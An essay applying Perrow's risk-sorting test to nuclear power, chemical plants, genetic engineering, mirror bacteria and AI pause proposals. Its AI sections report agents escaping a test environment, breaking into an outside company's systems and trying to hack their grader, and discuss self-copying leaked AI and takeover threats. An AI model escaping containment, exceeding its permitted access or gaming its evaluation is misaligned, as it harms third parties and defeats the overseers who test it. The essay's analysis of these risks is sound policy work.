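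In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that people accept or reject options, not risks, so no single number can express how much risk a society should accept. The answer depends on which alternatives people consider, and choosing a method for deciding is itself political. Fischhoff (1994) added in *Acceptable Risk* that anyone judging a technology's risks should also consider its benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed.

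Perrow's second axis, the cost of alternatives, partly answers this objection, since it required him to count the benefits of DNA work. But he gave each technology one position on the chart, although the cost of alternatives varies with the country, the year and whether the plant already exists.

### Nuclear power since 1984

Hannah Ritchie, of the research publication Our World in Data, estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution. Her figure for nuclear power is 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The coal figure comes from European plants of about two decades ago, and cleaner plants would do better, but the gap is very wide. The world's reactors produce roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year. At Ritchie's rate, producing that much electricity from coal would kill about 66,000 people a year. A reactor accident would have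 to kill about a million people every fifteen years for nuclear power to kill as many.

Severe accidents have been much smaller than that, although they may not be as rare as the industry once hoped. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette estimated in 2016 that, with the reactors then running, there was a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. These figures support Perrow's view that such accidents will keep happening. They give much less support to his 1984 estimate of their size, because Fukushima was enormously expensive but its radiation killed very few people.

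Germany carried out part of Perrow's recommendation after Fukushima, when it shut about half of its nuclear capacity, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to model what would have happened if the reactors in the first group had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of about $12 billion a year, far more than even high estimates of what the country saved in accident risk and waste. The published version in 2022 gave a lower cost but still traced most of it to air pollution. The deaths are model estimates that can't be matched to individual people, but on this evidence Germany should have closed its coal plants first.

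Renewable power makes Perrow's position easier to defend. He was too optimistic about solar power as a substitute in 1984, but the International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. A country deciding what to build can now often get cheap electricity from sun and wind, though it must also pay for storage or backup for when the weather is poor. Solar and wind cause about as few deaths per unit of electricity as nuclear power, so a country that can afford the storage or backup can avoid the risk of a nuclear catastrophe without accepting more ordinary deaths. The case for closing a working reactor is weaker, because its builders have already spent most of the money and coal or gas may replace the reactor for years.

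### Chemical plants since 1984

The Bhopal gas leak immediately killed about 2,000 people by Piccard's count, several times the hundreds that Perrow thought normal for a chemical accident (p. 343). Perhaps 8,000 more died later, and the gas injured several hundred thousand. Perrow wrote "normally", which allows for exceptions, but a test of catastrophic potential is meant to deal with exceptions.

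Perrow's mistake probably came from the record he used, in which petrochemical plants had "contributed very little to human suffering" by the standards of disasters (p. 120). Slovic and colleagues describe the same habit in people living on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. But when he wrote about nuclear power, Perrow insisted on looking at potential consequences, "not observed ones" (p. 323), and criticised engineers for relying on past deaths. If he had treated chemical plants the same way, he would have asked how many people lived within reach of the gas.

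This would not necessarily have put chemical plants in the group to abandon, since the whole industry would be very hard to replace. But some might have belonged in the group to restrict, with limits on how much poison a plant could store and how close people could live to it.

### Genetic engineering and mirror bacteria

The biologists' warnings about recombinant DNA began when Robert Pollack, of the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, called Paul Berg at Stanford to say that a hybrid organism might infect people. Berg was angry at first and then concerned (p. 297). In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, California, discussed how to control the work, and the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines the following year.

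In 1977 experts concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* most researchers used was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 the United States approved insulin made by altered bacteria. By the time Perrow put DNA work in the group of technologies to restrict, regulators had already lifted many of the restrictions. No known catastrophe followed. Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm came to regret it, because the public discussion had made remote dangers seem likely.

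A clean record like this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a system runs for N years without a catastrophe, statisticians can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 3/N. The roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 170 a year, and the 35 reactor-years with large reactors only a risk above about 1 in 12. Showing that the second invented system's risk was no more than 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, or 30 years with 1,000 identical copies. The copies would have to be independent, and nobody could make important changes to them during that time.

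The record can settle claims of larger risks. If Perrow had thought ordinary gene splicing would cause a disaster every few years, four decades without one would have proved him wrong. The record is also more reassuring when people understand why nothing happened. Evidence that the laboratory strain survived poorly outside the laboratory is more informative to regulators than a count of safe experiments, but it applies only to that kind of organism.

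Scientists cannot use either kind of evidence for an organism that nobody has built. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise the bacteria and that few natural predators could keep them in check, so an escape might cause lethal infections across many species. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, and some of the group had earlier hoped to help create them.

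"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work in the meantime. It did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. Little is therefore lost by going without mirror bacteria. No company depends on them and no patient takes a medicine they produce, whereas a country that gives up nuclear power has to replace plants that already supply its electricity.

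## How the test is used in arguments about pausing AI

Many writers on AI have borrowed Perrow's explanation of accidents, but very few have used his sorting of technologies into those to abandon, restrict or improve. The explanation helps predict whether an AI system will fail in ways nobody anticipated. A writer also needs the two axes of his chart, catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives, to decide whether anyone should build the system.

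### Writers who borrow the theory of accidents

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that AI systems have both properties that Perrow blamed for system accidents. They are complex because nobody can fully trace how a neural network reaches its decisions. When one fails, its operators may not know whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Many are also tightly coupled. Programs that trade shares or fight off cyberattacks act faster than a person can step in, and Maas feared a "flash war" in which rival military systems would trigger each other.

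He also shared Perrow's doubts about safety devices. Monitoring software adds parts that can fail, and operators come to trust it too much. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down while human operators were nominally in charge.

Maas allowed for exceptions, such as courts that consult an algorithm about sentencing, which move slowly enough for someone to catch a mistake, and hospitals, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe. He proposed improving AI systems by making them less opaque and less tightly coupled, limiting their speed or autonomy outside the settings they were built for, sharing incident reports, and varying their designs so that one flaw could not disable them all. He appealed to the precautionary principle but did not weigh catastrophic potential against the cost of alternatives.

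Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, compared AI's destructive potential to that of nuclear weapons. They agreed with Perrow that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and thought AI was less well understood than nuclear reactors. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers cleaning up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model, which then produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. They concluded that organisations should try to eliminate accidents and also keep those that happen from cascading into catastrophes.

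Perrow started from similar premises but drew a harsher conclusion about nuclear weapons. Containing accidents makes sense when they start small and spread slowly, but tightly coupled systems leave no time to do it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also warned that a leaked AI system could spread by copying until its developers lost control of it. They wanted, ideally, years of testing before work began on each new generation. This comes close to restricting the technology, although they did not use Perrow's groups.

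Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting towards failure as NASA did before the Challenger disaster, because each release without a disaster makes the next seem safe. They want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and prefer to study particular systems and the organisations around them.

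*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who applies Perrow's ideas to an AI deployment must explain which interactions matter. People who borrow them often skip this step. A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read is loosely coupled, but the same model could be tightly coupled if it ran a power station.

### Bianchi and colleagues on abandoning AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, present Perrow's sorting with only two groups, technologies to abandon and technologies to redesign. They then write that "Abandoning AI is not an option", arguing that AI is too entangled with future economic developments and that hopes for a better future usually depend on better AI.

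Both reasons concern the cost of alternatives, but the essay does not estimate this cost or compare it with anything. Perrow recommended closing nuclear plants despite the economic dislocation he expected, so entanglement alone is not enough reason to keep a technology.

In 2022, when GPT-3 was their example of a complex model, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that they did not assume "any fatal risks in AI any time soon", because AI systems were specialised and could not do tasks for which nobody had designed them. With catastrophic potential rated that low, AI would have fallen among the technologies to tolerate and improve on Perrow's chart, however cheap it was to replace. Their conclusion was reasonable for its time, but they assumed it instead of applying the test, and it does not carry over to systems that could kill many people.

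They also considered how hard a ban would be to enforce, which Perrow's chart leaves out. Few groups can build a nuclear reactor, but many can download and run an AI model, so a government would struggle to stop people from using existing models.

Leaving out Perrow's "restrict" category matters most in the debate about an AI pause, because many current proposals belong in it. The best-known calls for a pause or ban in 2025 and 2026 do not use Perrow's categories, but his two axes still help to show where supporters and opponents of those calls disagree.

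### What the proposals would stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had asked for an international halt a month earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under both proposals, developers would abandon superintelligence for now.

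Other proposals would restrict AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

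Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but said this did not mean halting the training of models. He wanted outside evaluators working in each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

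Anthropic's first voluntary limit is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not slow down. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the time Amodei says he needs.

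### How large the catastrophe could be

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose the goals that result. They expect a superintelligence to kill everyone while pursuing its own goals. If they are right, superintelligence has more catastrophic potential than anything Perrow rated. Its victims would also include all the future generations who would never be born.

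Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control. Perrow's "normal accident" uses the word in a different sense. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent concept. They favour resilience and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

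Perrow gave similar advice in 2007, when he proposed making the targets of disasters smaller. Resilience works for disasters that some people survive. An essay written in January for Imagining the Digital Future (2026) objects that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI. The policy disagreement therefore starts with a disagreement about whether AI could cause human extinction.

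Perrow rated a technology's potential for catastrophe, not its probability, so his test seems to favour those who fear that AI could cause extinction. But they still have to show a believable path to it. Otherwise a critic could put any technology in the "abandon" category by imagining a bad enough accident. An analyst can estimate a reactor's worst accident from its radioactive contents and the people downwind, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a superintelligence that does not exist. Many of the people building these systems fear them, which is a good reason not to rate AI's catastrophic potential low, but the rating is far less certain than Perrow's rating of reactors.

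In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI's danger as fixed, arguing that the risks depend heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Perrow would have doubted that everyone would do their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether an industry racing for customers and investors should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race.

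### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues report that the agents chained several security weaknesses together. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He also says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

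This is good evidence that such systems are prone to accidents. Several weaknesses combined in a way the developers had evidently not prepared for, much as Perrow would have expected. Unlike a stuck valve, the agents also looked for ways around the barriers. Engineers who add a second barrier to a reactor can hope that both will not fail at once, but an agent that has found a way past one barrier may search for a way past the next.

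The incident also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. These agents harmed an outside company while they were still under evaluation, so rules that applied only to released products would have come too late.

The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if this forecast came true, the damage would count as a catastrophe on Perrow's chart only if many people died, for example because hospitals or power grids failed. Extinction would require further steps that no incident has tested. Maas had worried that AI might give few warnings because nobody would recognise a near-accident. This one was easy to recognise,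 and companies can learn from it while the harm is still small.

### What a pause would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, asks whether fear of AI-designed viruses should stop people from building systems that might also design a universal vaccine. If these hopes are realistic, a permanent ban would mean giving up enormous medical benefits.

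A pause would delay the benefits of advanced AI instead of giving them up. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the world's total. A one-year delay would then lead to 30 million more deaths, but with about 8 billion people alive, it would save more lives than that on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by over 0.4 percentage points. Even a precise figure for the benefits would not end the dispute, because someone who thinks extinction impossible will find the delay indefensible, while someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent may find it justified.

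Narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits of general ones during a pause. Hendrycks and his co-authors noted in 2023 that AI already predicted the structure of proteins better than people could, without being superintelligent. But narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Replacing general systems with narrow ones would reduce the benefits lost in a pause, but it would not remove every catastrophic risk.

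### Racing a rival

Perrow answered the claim that strict safety rules would let Japan take the genetic engineering market, an early version of the argument that a country must not slow down. He replied that the public would get the same benefits from Japanese products, and that a lower risk of catastrophe would more than make up for American firms' losses (pp. 310–311).

His reply works for a product such as insulin, which American patients can buy from a Japanese firm, but less well for an organism that escapes from a Japanese laboratory and spreads to America. Strict American rules would not prevent that escape, and might make it more likely if the work moved somewhere with weaker safeguards.

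This weakness is more serious for AI. If a rival's superintelligence could kill everyone, a country that stopped alone would still be in danger. Its rival might also gain stronger weapons, an advantage the country could not buy as it could buy insulin. Perrow's reply therefore does not justify one country stopping while others continue.

The case for racing has a similar weakness. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Building such an AI first is an advantage only if the winner can control it. A government that doubts it could has a strong reason to seek an agreement under which both sides slow down.

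An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought such an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". Perrow had the same problem with nuclear weapons, which he wanted to abandon although rival states held them. His chart measures what society would lose without a technology, but not whether anyone can persuade a rival to give it up.

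### Which AI to sort

The result of the test depends heavily on what a writer places on the chart. "All AI" includes spam filters, translation programs and medical software as well as the most advanced agents. Most of these could not cause a catastrophe, and replacing all of them would be very expensive, so the category belongs with the technologies to tolerate and improve. Bianchi and colleagues were right that nobody should abandon AI as a whole, but the main pause proposals do not ask for that.

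Nobody depends on a superintelligence yet, so giving up the attempt to train one would not close any hospitals or factories. The same is true of mirror bacteria. But supporters of superintelligence expect enormous benefits, as supporters of recombinant DNA research did, and the promise of that research led Perrow to class it as a technology to restrict rather than abandon. On Perrow's reasoning, training a superintelligence should be restricted if the benefits are likely and a restriction can keep the danger low, but abandoned if no restriction could do so.

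Regulators would also need to know when a company was about to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that new abilities can appear suddenly during training, so a rule that covers only superintelligence might take effect too late. A workable rule has to cover something inspectors can see in advance, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre, so it will also cover some harmless projects.

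Agents that control power grids, water supplies or weapons are easier to classify under Perrow's test. They are good candidates for restriction because a failure could kill many people and operators can often keep using the older controls at modest cost. People who disagree about superintelligence could still agree to restrict these agents. Narayanan and Kapoor support regulating AI in highly consequential uses, and cite the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after automated trading contributed to a stock market crash in 2010. Maas's proposals to reduce coupling would serve the same purpose. Such rules would not be enough by themselves, however, because agents can break into systems where nobody deployed them, as happened at Hugging Face.
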